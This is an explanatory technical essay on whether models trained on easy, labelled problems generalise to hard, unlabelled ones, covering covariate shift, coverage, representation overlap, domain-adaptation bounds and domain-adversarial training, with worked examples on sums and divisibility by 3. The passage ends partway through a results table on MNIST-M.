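# Overlap Between Easy and Hard Problems in Input Space and in Learned Representations

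## Easy and hard problems as two distributions

A machine learning model usually learns from examples paired with the right answer, called the label. People can label school arithmetic reliably, but they are much less reliable on research-level physics, where they often most want a model's answers. So they often train a model on easy problems and then use it on hard ones, where its performance depends on what carries over from training. Easy and hard problems may differ greatly as text but still be close inside the model, because a neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it answers, and two very different texts can end up with similar lists.

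Labels on hard problems can be unreliable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, report that people with or working towards a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 difficult questions, also has errors in its answer key. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the whole set. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Those 689 are not all wrong, as some needed a specialist the reviewers did not have. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit the test's physics questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They removed 86 of 202 questions for faulty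 statements or faulty reference answers, and the model's score on the rest was 78.7%, up from 47.3% before the removal. Training a model on the original answer key would have taught it some of these mistakes.

Some tasks have no answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is behaving honestly. People make systematic errors when judging such designs, so a model trained on their approval would learn those errors. An alternative is to train the model on a related task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and rely on the skill transferring to experiment design. But nobody can directly measure whether the skill has transferred, because that would require reliable judgements of the designs, so one needs some other reason to expect success.

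### The setup

The mathematics comes from domain adaptation, the study of how a predictor trained on one kind of data performs on another. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses two probability distributions, a source and a target. Here the source is the distribution of easy problems, and the learner receives inputs x from it together with their labels y. The target is the distribution of hard problems, and the learner receives only inputs from it. An input is the problem as given, such as a string of text or a grid of pixels, and the input space is the set of all possible inputs. The model computes a representation z = φ(x), and its last part, the head f, maps z to the answer f(φ(x)). The error on either distribution is the probability of a wrong answer on a problem drawn from it. Training can reduce the error on easy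 problems, but the error that matters is the one on hard problems, which the learner can't compute because it has no labels for them.

In a toy case using addition, the easy problems are sums of two two-digit numbers, like 47+86, and the hard problems are sums of two ten-digit numbers. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 easy problems and about 8 × 10¹⁹ hard ones. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have nonzero probability under it. Easy problems are all five characters long and hard ones are all 21, so the two supports have no strings in common.

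Easy and hard problems share the same label rule, meaning the probability of each answer given the input. For sums, the true total has probability 1 and every other answer has probability 0, however many digits there are. When the input distribution changes between source and target but the label rule stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift, an assumption that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In symbols, with S for source and T for target, p_S(x) differs from p_T(x) while p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x).

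Two distributions overlap if their supports share a region. Coverage is stricter and not symmetric. The easy distribution p_S covers the hard distribution p_T if, for some fixed ε > 0, p_S(x) ≥ ε wherever p_T(x) > 0. For example, an easy set of two-digit sums would overlap with a hard set containing sums of every length up to ten digits, but would not cover it. An easy set containing every length up to ten digits would cover a hard set of ten-digit sums.

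### What the easy labels leave open

Suppose a model has trained on all 8,100 two-digit sums and gets every one right. It may have learned to add column by column and carry, or it may have stored the 8,100 answers in a table. It could also have learned to add correctly below five digits and answer 0 otherwise, a rule that fits every label it has seen. All three possible models give the same answers on the easy problems, but they differ on the hard ones. More easy data cannot distinguish them because the training set already contains every two-digit sum.

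Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a proof about every possible learning algorithm. They place easy problems on the odd-numbered marks of a finely divided line and hard problems on the even-numbered marks, so the two sets can be arbitrarily close together without sharing a point. Every easy problem is labelled 0. One candidate rule also labels every hard problem 0, while another labels them all 1, and both rules fit all the easy data. Covariate shift holds trivially under either rule, because no point occurs in both distributions and so none can be labelled differently in each. For any predictor the algorithm produces, the error rates on the hard problems under the two rules add up to 1, so the predictor is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. This is true however many labelled easy problems or unlabelled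 hard ones the algorithm has seen.

This is a worst case. Someone can choose between the candidates if they have reason to think that the rule is simple, or that it treats neighbouring points alike, but that reason has to come from something other than the labels. A child who has learned to carry, for example, will get ten-digit sums right without having seen one before.

The proof also shows why the definition of coverage includes ε. Ben-David and colleagues point out that one could make the supports match by adding a minute probability of each hard input to the easy distribution, but the learner would still fail in their examples because a finite training set would almost never contain the added points. Even real coverage does not ensure that a training set contains most of the possible inputs. If an easy set were spread evenly over all sums of up to ten digits, each sum would have a probability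 of about 10⁻²⁰, and any training set would contain only a tiny fraction of them. In a space that large, the learner still needs some link between the answers to different problems.

Where coverage holds, a standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each easy example (the penalty for a wrong answer) by p_T(x)/p_S(x). Examples that are more common in the hard set than in the easy set then count more, and the weighted average estimates the loss on hard problems. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu et al., 2023) proves that the weighted loss equals the true loss in expectation if the training support covers the test support, and is too low otherwise, because no training example represents the uncovered part. In the extreme case of the sums, every two-digit sum has probability zero among the hard problems,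 so every weight is zero and the method estimates zero loss for any model. The paper's fix is to add labelled examples from the uncovered region, which are unavailable when people cannot label hard problems.

### Why inputs seldom overlap

Easy and hard problems tend to overlap less in realistic inputs than in the sums, because realistic inputs have many more features, and the two sets can differ in any of them.

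Researchers in medical and social statistics compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, and they need the two groups to overlap. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) works out what this requires when there are many measurements per person. The argument can be carried over to easy and hard problems. Suppose equal numbers of each are mixed together, and a classifier guesses from a problem's features which set it came from. Strict overlap means that, whatever the features are, the probability that the problem is hard stays between some η and 1 − η. No classifier can then be right more than a fraction 1 − η of the time, which is 90% when η = 0.1.

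The cap stays the same as the number of features grows, so the average feature can reveal less about whether a problem is easy or hard. For p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and with η still at 0.1, the bound that D'Amour and colleagues derive limits the average gap between the easy mean and the hard mean to about 2.67/√p. The limit is 0.27 standard deviations at 100 features and 0.027 at 10,000, where the two sets must have nearly identical means on almost every feature. Strict overlap applies in both directions and coverage needs only one, but D'Amour and colleagues say that many of their results adapt to one-way versions.

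Another of their results works as a rough test. If some classifier can tell easy problems from hard ones with 99% accuracy, then at most a tenth of the problems lie in the region where η = 0.1 holds. For the sums, a classifier that counts characters is always right, so the region is empty.

However, the bound on the gaps stops shrinking when the features are so strongly correlated that almost all their variation lies along a few directions. For example, ten thousand measurements that all reflect three underlying quantities behave more like three measurements than ten thousand. D'Amour and colleagues suggest methods that alter the features to remove information about which group a case belongs to while keeping what the comparison needs.

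### Hard in which sense

All of this assumes that someone has already sorted the problems into easy and hard. The sorting can be based on school grade, the number of steps in the solution, the length of the question or answer, or how often models fail, and the results differ considerably depending on which measure is used.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for models from the answers of several thousand language models to each of six question sets. Their method, borrowed from educational testing, gives each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ, with the chance of a correct answer equal to 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). They compared the order of difficulty with human measures by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The number of solution steps had a correlation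 of 0.49 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) but −0.08 on MATH (harder mathematics problems). Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions). A measure that is a fair guide to difficulty on one set can therefore have no relation to it, or a slightly negative one, on another. Hase and colleagues also found fairly low correlations among seven measures of their own, although models did worse on harder questions by all seven.

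The practical problem concerns tasks that are hard in yet another sense, in that people struggle to label them. Researchers can hardly test models on such tasks directly, because they need correct answers to score a model. They instead use a proxy such as grade level. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot. A result about overlap under one proxy may not hold under another, so anyone claiming that hard problems overlap with easy ones has to specify which sense of "hard" they mean.

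If difficulty is a fixed property of each problem, a cut-off makes every problem either easy or hard, so no input belongs to both sets. How much the sets overlap under a coarser description depends on how difficulty is measured. If sums are sorted by number of digits, the easy and hard ones differ visibly in length. Kordi and colleagues instead sorted questions by how often models fail, and found roughly equal numbers in every band of difficulty at each grade level or number of steps. Knowing only the grade level would therefore barely help someone guess whether a question was easy or hard for a model.

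A learned representation can be a coarser description of this kind, and some training methods push it to make the two sets look alike. But coarsening involves a tradeoff, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents as a tension between two assumptions. Keeping more information about each case makes it more plausible that both groups follow the same rule but less plausible that they overlap, and discarding information does the reverse. If a representation of sums kept only the last digit of each number, two-digit and ten-digit problems would overlap completely, but the head could work out only the last digit of the total. The two questions about hard problems are therefore whether they can overlap with easy ones in the representation when they don't in the inputs, and, if so, whether that is enough for a model to get the hard answers right.

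## How a representation can create overlap that the inputs lack

A representation creates overlap when it maps an easy input and a hard input to the same z. Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number is divisible by 3, with 0 to 9 as the easy problems and 10 to 99 as the hard ones, all equally likely within their set. No number is in both sets. But if a model keeps only the last digit, the easy input 3 and the hard inputs 13, 23, ..., 93 all map to z = 3, so the two supports overlap there.

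Keeping only the last digit can give an easy and a hard problem the same z because it is a many-to-one map. A one-to-one map never gives two different problems the same z, but it can bring the easy and hard sets closer together. For example, dividing every number by 1,000 puts the easy problems between 0 and 0.009 and the hard ones between 0.010 and 0.099. All of them are then within 0.1 of each other, but the two sets share no values.

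### Why overlap costs information

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes. For distributions over separate values, such as whole numbers, *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) writes it as

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if their supports are disjoint. It also fixes how well any classifier can tell easy problems from hard ones in an equal mixture, since the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

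A representation can reduce this distance but never increase it:

TV(p_S(z), p_T(z)) ≤ TV(p_S(x), p_T(x)).

This is the data-processing inequality, which *Beyond Trajectory Matching* (2026) proves in a few lines. For any set B of representation values, let A be the set of all inputs that φ maps into B. A problem's z is in B exactly when its x is in A, so B has the same probability as A among easy problems, and likewise among hard problems. The gap between the easy and hard probabilities is therefore the same for B as for A. Since this holds for every B, the largest gap over sets of representation values cannot exceed the largest gap over all sets of inputs, which is the distance on the right.

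If φ is one-to-one, every set of inputs is of this kind, and the two sides are equal. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes that the same holds for any measure of distance that obeys the inequality, because a one-to-one map only relabels the outcomes. So if easy and hard problems share no inputs, their total variation distance stays at 1 under every one-to-one map.

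To get below 1, φ has to merge inputs. The sum above shrinks only where φ merges an input that is more common among the easy problems with one that is more common among the hard ones. Both inputs then have the same z, so it is impossible to tell from z alone which one the model received. Creating overlap that the inputs lack therefore always loses some information about the input, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the information mattered for the answer.

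### Language models keep different prompts apart

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token. It uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the map from prompts to last-token vectors is one-to-one in the usual kind of language model. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. If such a function is nonzero for some weights, it can be zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability 1, and the proof shows that no finite number of training steps moves them into it.

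The team also looked for exceptions in six models. They compared 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

The theorem assumes that weights and vectors are exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the model's output probabilities and notes the same caveat. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector if prompts can be long enough. But *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested large sets of prompts on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found no two with the same vector, even after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number.

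If easy and hard prompts are all different texts, their full vectors do not strictly overlap, so a claim that they overlap inside a language model has to mean that their vectors are close. Closeness can become overlap if we divide the representation space into cells and record only which cell each vector falls in. A head that gives nearby vectors nearly the same output has much the same effect.

Recording only the cell maps many inputs to one, so it can merge inputs with different answers. Suppose a model represents each number x by its remainder on division by 3, plus x/1,000. This is one-to-one, with 3 at 0.003, 33 at 0.033 and 4 at 1.004. Rounding down to a whole number leaves only the remainder, which merges 3 with 33, and these have the same answer. If the model instead used the last digit plus x/1,000, then 3 would be at 3.003 and 13 at 3.013, and rounding down would merge them even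 though their answers differ. Larger cells create more overlap, but they are also more likely to merge inputs with different answers.

### Two conditions for getting hard problems right

A head that does as well as possible on the easy problems will also do as well as z allows on the hard ones if two conditions hold. The first is that every hard problem has a z that also occurs among the labeled easy problems, even if its x does not. The second is that the label rule given z is the same for easy and hard problems, p_S(y | z) = p_T(y | z), at every z where hard problems occur. At each such z, the head's answers are then right as often for hard problems as for easy ones.

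When both conditions hold, the error at each z is the same for easy and hard problems, and the overall errors differ only because some values of z are more common in one set. If no z is more than c times as common among hard problems as among easy ones, the overall error on hard problems is at most c times the overall error on easy ones.

Coverage and a shared label rule can each hold without the other. If the model uses z = x, covariate shift guarantees the same label rule, but there is no coverage when the inputs are disjoint. A constant map sends every input to a single value, so coverage is complete, but the head has to give the same answer to every problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses such a map to show that matching distributions are not enough. In the divisibility task, the best constant answer is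 "no", which is wrong for four of the ten easy numbers, so the easy labels are enough to expose the failure.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, proved that conditions very like these two are both necessary and sufficient for a worst-case guarantee. They consider a family of distributions, any of which may be the source or the target. The learner has unlimited source data, and a representation is judged by the worst target performance among the heads that do best on the source. Given covariate shift, and given that every possible answer occurs in every distribution, a representation is optimal exactly when a single head can do as well on all the distributions as any predictor that works from the inputs, and z has the same support in all of them. Coverage requires only that the source's support contain the target's, but here the supports must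 be equal because any distribution can be the source or the target.

### How merging changes the label rule

It may seem that the second condition follows from covariate shift, since the right answer to each input is the same whichever set the input comes from. Johansson and colleagues show why it doesn't. For inputs with separate values, the label rule given z among hard problems is

p_T(y | z) = Σ p(y | x) p_T(x) / Σ p_T(x),

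where both sums run over the inputs x with φ(x) = z. The same formula with p_S in place of p_T gives the rule among easy problems. Each is an average of p(y | x) over the inputs that φ has merged, weighted by how common those inputs are. Covariate shift makes p(y | x) the same in both averages, but the weights differ, and when the inputs are disjoint the two averages have no inputs in common. The mismatch can add to the hard error by an amount that Johansson and colleagues call η, which nobody can measure without hard labels.

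The weights do not matter if all the inputs merged at z have the same label rule, because an average of equal numbers is the same under any weighting. Johansson and colleagues wrote that the two rules agree for general distributions only if φ is one-to-one. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, pointed out that this is too strict and derived the exact condition for hard distributions whose support lies within the easy one. The label rule carries over from x to z for all of them if and only if φ is sufficient on the easy data, meaning that p_S(y | z) = p_S(y | x), so the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once z is known. A representation that is not sufficient may still work for some of these distributions, but not all.

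A sufficient representation can discard much of the input, and theory suggests that this helps. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) study a method that learns a d-dimensional representation of p-dimensional inputs, then applies importance weighting to the representation instead of the inputs. If the representation is sufficient, their upper bound on the excess loss (the loss beyond the best achievable) shrinks with the number of examples n roughly as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures how smooth the functions involved are. Weighting the original inputs replaces d with p. With β = 1, halving the bound takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many examples if d = 3, but 2¹⁰² times as many if p = 100. These rates assume that the easy inputs already cover the hard ones and that the representation is sufficient. If a learned representation is not fully sufficient,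 the bound includes further error from lost information and from label rules that no longer match between easy and hard inputs.

### Divisibility by 3 in full

At least two representations look good on the available data for the divisibility task. One is the last digit. Another is the remainder when the sum of the digits is divided by 3. For 57, the sum is 5 + 7 = 12 and the remainder is 0. Because 10a + b = 9a + (a + b), a number and the sum of its digits always leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so the number is divisible by 3 exactly when that remainder is 0.

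If z is the remainder after division by 3, the easy numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 have z = 0, 1, 4 and 7 have z = 1, and 2, 5 and 8 have z = 2. A head fitted to the easy labels predicts "yes" at 0 and "no" at 1 and 2, with no errors. Of the 90 hard numbers, 30 fall at each value, so the easy set covers them. Every number at a given z has the same answer, so the label rule is the same in both sets and the head gets all 90 hard numbers right.

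When z is the last digit, each easy number has its own value of z. The head outputs "yes" at 0, 3, 6 and 9 and "no" at the other six digits, again with no errors. Each digit also ends nine of the hard numbers, so coverage is complete here too. But among the nine hard numbers that end in 3, only 33, 63 and 93 are divisible by 3, so the averaging formula gives p_S(yes | z = 3) = 1 for the easy set and p_T(yes | z = 3) = 3/9 for the hard set. p_T(yes | z) is 3/9 at every other digit too, because three of the nine tens digits always make the number divisible by 3. The head is therefore wrong on six hard numbers at each of the four "yes" digits and on three at each of the six "no" digits, for a total of 24 + 18 = 42 errors in 90, or 46.7%.

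| | Remainder of the digit sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 10 easy numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Hard numbers whose z also occurs among easy ones | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Distribution of z, easy | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 for each digit |
| Distribution of z, hard | 1/3 for each value | 0.1 for each digit |
| Total variation distance between them | 0.067 | 0 |
| Errors on the 90 hard numbers | 0 | 42 |

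Only the bottom row requires hard labels. Among the other rows, only the distance distinguishes the two representations. It is smaller for the last digit, which has exactly the same distribution in both sets. A classifier given only the remainder could still tell easy numbers from hard ones with 53.3% accuracy, slightly better than chance. A method that selects for low easy error and then for the smallest distance would therefore choose the last digit.

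### What the available data leave undecided

A better choice of distance would not solve this. Suppose the question were whether the number ends in 0, 3, 6 or 9. The ten easy labels and the unlabelled hard numbers would be the same, but now predicting from the last digit would be right for every hard number, and predicting from the remainder would make the 42 errors. As in the proof by Ben-David and colleagues, any procedure that uses only easy labels and unlabelled hard inputs must produce the same predictor for both questions. The two questions have opposite answers for 42 of the hard numbers, so the predictor makes at least 21 errors on one of them. Coverage in z does not remove this limit, because either question allows a representation with complete coverage and no easy errors.

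The two heads disagree on 42 of the 90 unlabelled numbers, so at least one must be doing badly. They also differ in how often they answer "yes" on hard numbers: 40% of the time for the last-digit head and 33.3% for the remainder head. Someone who knew that a third of the hard numbers were divisible by 3 could use this difference to choose the remainder head, which is correct, but someone who assumed the share was 40%, as it is among the easy numbers, would choose the last-digit head.

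Tasche proposes checking for sufficiency to catch representations with a fatal flaw. With labels for all the numbers from 0 to 99, this check would reject the last digit as a representation, because 3 and 13 share a last digit but have different answers. But the last digit passes if only 0 to 9 are labelled, because no two of those numbers share one. When hard inputs lie outside the easy support, Tasche's theorem does not apply, and a representation can pass the check on easy inputs but still merge easy and hard inputs that have different answers.

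In an example from Johansson and colleagues, even the distance between the easy and hard distributions does not show which representation will work on hard points. Inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. Easy points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and hard points fill the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both sets, and a head using either one can classify every easy point correctly. For the horizontal coordinate, that head predicts 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which is wrong for every hard point. A head using the vertical coordinate also gets every hard point right, but the available data cannot identify that coordinate as the better representation. Zhao and colleagues give a stronger example, with inputs on two intervals, in which a map makes the easy and hard distributions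 match but the easy and hard errors of any head then add up to 1.

Ruan and colleagues prove a general version of this difficulty. If a representation is chosen from source data alone, then for every target outside the source's support on which it beats a constant representation, there are many others on which it does worse than the constant one. In the divisibility task, for example, always answering "no" makes 30 errors on the hard numbers, while answering from the last digit makes 42.

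If people could label a few hard problems, they could test whether a rule that fits the easy problems also holds for the hard ones. The label of a randomly chosen hard number contradicts the last-digit rule with probability 42/90, and at least one of four such labels does so with a probability of about 92%. Where people cannot label any hard problems, they need some other knowledge of what a representation can safely discard. Ruan and colleagues use image captions. A photograph of a dog and a sketch of one often have similar captions, so training a model to match images to captions, as OpenAI did with CLIP, encourages it to give the two pictures similar vectors. However, some captions mention that a picture is a sketch, and the method works only for labels that depend on things captions describe.

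## Training a representation to look the same on both sets

In the divisibility example, the last digit has the same distribution among easy and hard numbers, yet a head that reads only the last digit gets 42 of the 90 hard numbers wrong. A widely used family of methods nevertheless trains networks to produce representations that have the same distribution on easy and hard problems, a property called domain invariance. The argument for these methods rests on a theorem that puts an upper bound on the error on hard problems.

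### The bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider predictors that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some class H, such as all linear classifiers. Write err_S(h) for the error of a predictor h on easy problems and err_T(h) for its error on hard ones. For every h in H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The middle term is a distance between the easy and hard distributions, called the HΔH divergence. Any two predictors h and h′ disagree on some set of inputs. Let dis_S(h, h′) be the probability that an easy problem falls in that set, and dis_T(h, h′) the probability that a hard one does. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these probabilities that any pair in H can produce:

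d_HΔH = 2 max |dis_S(h, h′) − dis_T(h, h′)|.

The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, err_S(h) + err_T(h), of any single h in H. It is small if one predictor in H can do well on both sets.

The proof compares h with h*, the predictor that achieves λ. If h gets a hard problem wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree, so

err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*).

By the definition of the divergence, h and h* can't disagree much more often on hard problems than on easy ones:

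dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH.

And they can disagree on an easy problem only if one of them is wrong about it:

dis_S(h, h*) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + err_S(h*) + err_T(h*), where the last two terms sum to λ. The first and third steps both use the triangle inequality, with disagreement as the distance. The proof does not assume that easy and hard problems share a label rule, but λ is large if the rules differ so that no single predictor in H has low error on both sets.

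### Why this divergence and not total variation

A similar bound holds with total variation distance, but that distance is 1 whenever the two sets share no inputs, and nobody can estimate it reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. The HΔH divergence measures only how much the rate of disagreement between two predictors in H can differ between the sets, so it can be small even when they share no inputs.

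The finely divided line from the impossibility proof, with easy problems on the odd marks and hard ones on the even marks, is an example. Suppose H contains only threshold rules, which output 1 on one side of some point and 0 on the other. Two such rules disagree either on an interval or on everything outside one, and any interval contains nearly the same fraction of the odd marks as of the even marks, so the divergence is close to 0. If all the labels are 0, then λ is also 0 and the bound guarantees a low hard error. But if the easy labels are all 0 and the hard labels are all 1, every threshold rule has a joint error close to 1, so λ is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing about the hard error.

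This also gives a usable definition of overlap inside a language model, where different prompts never have exactly the same vector. Two sets of vectors are close, in this sense, if any two heads from a given class disagree about equally often on both sets.

Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels for the hard inputs by training a classifier to distinguish easy inputs from hard ones, using equal numbers of each. If the best classifier in the relevant class has an error rate of e, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. At 90% accuracy the divergence is 1.6, so even if λ is 0, the bound allows the error on hard inputs to be up to 80 percentage points higher than the error on easy ones. The best classifier is difficult to find in practice, and using a worse one underestimates the divergence.

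Estimating from a sample also requires an allowance for chance. With m unlabelled inputs of each kind, the allowance is

4 √((2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that predictors in H can label in every possible way. With v = 10, a million inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.07. With v equal to a million, it is about 21.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for a class that rich the theorem guarantees nothing. Large neural networks are at least that rich, which means that the bound has served more as a guide to designing them than as a guarantee of how they will perform.

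### From the bound to a training method

The bound also applies to representations. For a fixed map φ, H is a class of heads that take z = φ(x) as input, and the divergence is between the easy and hard distributions of z. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a version of the bound in this form and pointed out that φ affects both the easy error and the divergence. They suggested learning φ by minimising a combination of the two instead of choosing it by rules of thumb.

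That leaves out λ, which also depends on φ and which nobody can compute without labels for the hard problems. The paper assumes that λ is small for any reasonable representation. Ben-David and colleagues knew that one can construct cases where some predictor fits the easy data but none fits both sets, but they believed such cases do not occur in realistic problems if the class of predictors is rich enough.

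To see what each term does in the divisibility example, let H contain every possible head. Half the divergence then equals the total variation distance, because for any set of z values, some two heads disagree on exactly that set.

| | The number itself | Remainder of the digit sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy error of the fitted head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0.067 | 0 |
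| λ | 0 | 0 | 0.467 |
| Bound on the hard error | 1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| Actual hard error | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.467 |

The bound holds in every column. For the last digit, both terms that training can reduce are already zero, and λ accounts for all of the hard error.

In the 2007 paper, Ben-David and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, using software that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They trained it on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on abstracts of biomedical papers, comparing three representations. The original representation had about three million yes-or-no features. Its training loss was very low, but its estimated divergence was 1.80 out of a possible 2, and its error on the biomedical text was 25.3%. A random compression to 200 numbers reduced the divergence to 0.22 but lost so much information that the error rose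 to 56.1%. The third method, structural correspondence learning, also produces 200 numbers, but bases them on how often each feature occurs alongside features that are common in both kinds of text. Its divergence was 0.21, its training loss was fairly low, and its error was the lowest of the three, at 21.6%. This fits the theory, though the error was only 3.7 percentage points lower than with the original representation.

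### The domain-adversarial network

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, built a neural network that learns φ in the proposed way. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed it further and tested it more widely in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. The network's feature extractor computes the representation z = φ(x). The label head f uses z to predict the answer, and the domain classifier g uses z to estimate the probability that the input came from the hard set.

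Training looks for a balance point of

L_label(φ, f) − α L_domain(φ, g),

where L_label is the head's loss on easy problems, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on both sets, and α is the weight on the penalty. (The two papers call this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with the joint error.) The feature extractor and the head try to make the expression small, while the domain classifier tries to make it large. In the image experiments, each step of training goes as follows.

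1. Take a batch of 128 inputs, half of them easy with labels and half of them hard without labels.
2. Compute z for every input. Run the head on the easy half and the domain classifier on the whole batch, and compute both losses.
3. Change the head's weights to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier's weights to reduce the domain loss.
4. Change the feature extractor's weights to reduce the label loss and *increase* the domain loss.

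If θ stands for the weights of the feature extractor and μ for the size of the step, the last change is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − α ∂L_domain/∂θ).

Without the second minus sign, this would be ordinary training on two tasks at once, and the feature extractor would learn features that help distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

Standard software computes such changes by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from a loss to find how each weight affects that loss. To get the minus sign, Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes z forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −α on the way back. The rest of the network trains as usual, so a programmer can add the method to almost any network that trains by backpropagation.

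Suppose z is a single number and hard problems currently have larger values than easy ones. The domain classifier learns to predict "hard" when z is large. An ordinary gradient would push the hard values up and the easy values down, making the two sets easier to classify. The reversed gradient pushes the values towards each other until the classifier can no longer use z to tell the sets apart. The network could also achieve this by giving every input the same z, but the label loss discourages that.

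The domain classifier starts out untrained, so its early gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised α gradually, setting it to 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. With this schedule, α is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. After training, the domain classifier is no longer needed, and the model answers hard problems with the feature extractor and the head.

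This algorithm is fairly loosely connected to the theorem. The domain classifier's error bounds the HΔH divergence only if the classifier can represent the disagreement between any two heads. Ganin and Lempitsky describe a design that could do this, in which two copies of the head feed a small network that checks whether their outputs differ. In their experiments they used simpler classifiers and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. If such a classifier does no better than chance, the two distributions may match, or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

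Under covariate shift, matching the distributions of z doesn't guarantee that the model will be as accurate on the target as on the source, although Ganin and Lempitsky also wrote that it would. The label can still depend on z differently in the source and target, as in the example of the last digit.

### Other distances, and choosing the settings

The domain classifier is one way to measure how far apart the two distributions of z are, and other methods replace it with a formula. Maximum mean discrepancy maps each z to a much larger set of features and compares the average features of the easy and hard sets. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it still shrinks as two disjoint sets approach each other. Other penalties require only that the easy set cover the hard one.

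Ganin and colleagues compared their adversarial network with one that uses maximum mean discrepancy, on photographs of office objects. The labelled photographs came from Amazon's website and the target photographs from a webcam. The adversarial network classified 73.0% correctly and the other network 68.5%, compared with 64.2% without adaptation. However, all of these methods are designed to make the representation look the same on both sets, and if the representation were just the last digit, any of the distances between the sets would be zero.

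Each method also has settings, such as α and the length of training, that researchers have to choose without hard labels. For some experiments, Ganin and colleagues chose these settings by reverse validation. They trained a model in the usual way and used it to label the hard inputs. They then trained a second model in the opposite direction, using the hard inputs and their guessed labels as the labelled set, and tested it on held-back easy problems. If the first model's guesses are poor, the second model will often do badly.

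But reverse validation can miss a consistent mistake. In the divisibility example, a model that reads the last digit would label 13 and 23 "yes" because 3 is a "yes". A second model that learned from these labels by reading the last digit would get all ten easy numbers right. Reverse validation would therefore give the last digit the same perfect score as the remainder.

### What the method achieved

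The best-known test uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits on a plain background. Ganin and Lempitsky made the target set, MNIST-M, by blending the digits with patches of colour photographs, taking the difference between the two images at each pixel. People can still read the blended digits easily, but a network trained on the plain ones does poorly on them. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the target set for this pair and three others from the same paper. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB photographs of German traffic signs.

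| Labelled set → target set | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.5 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
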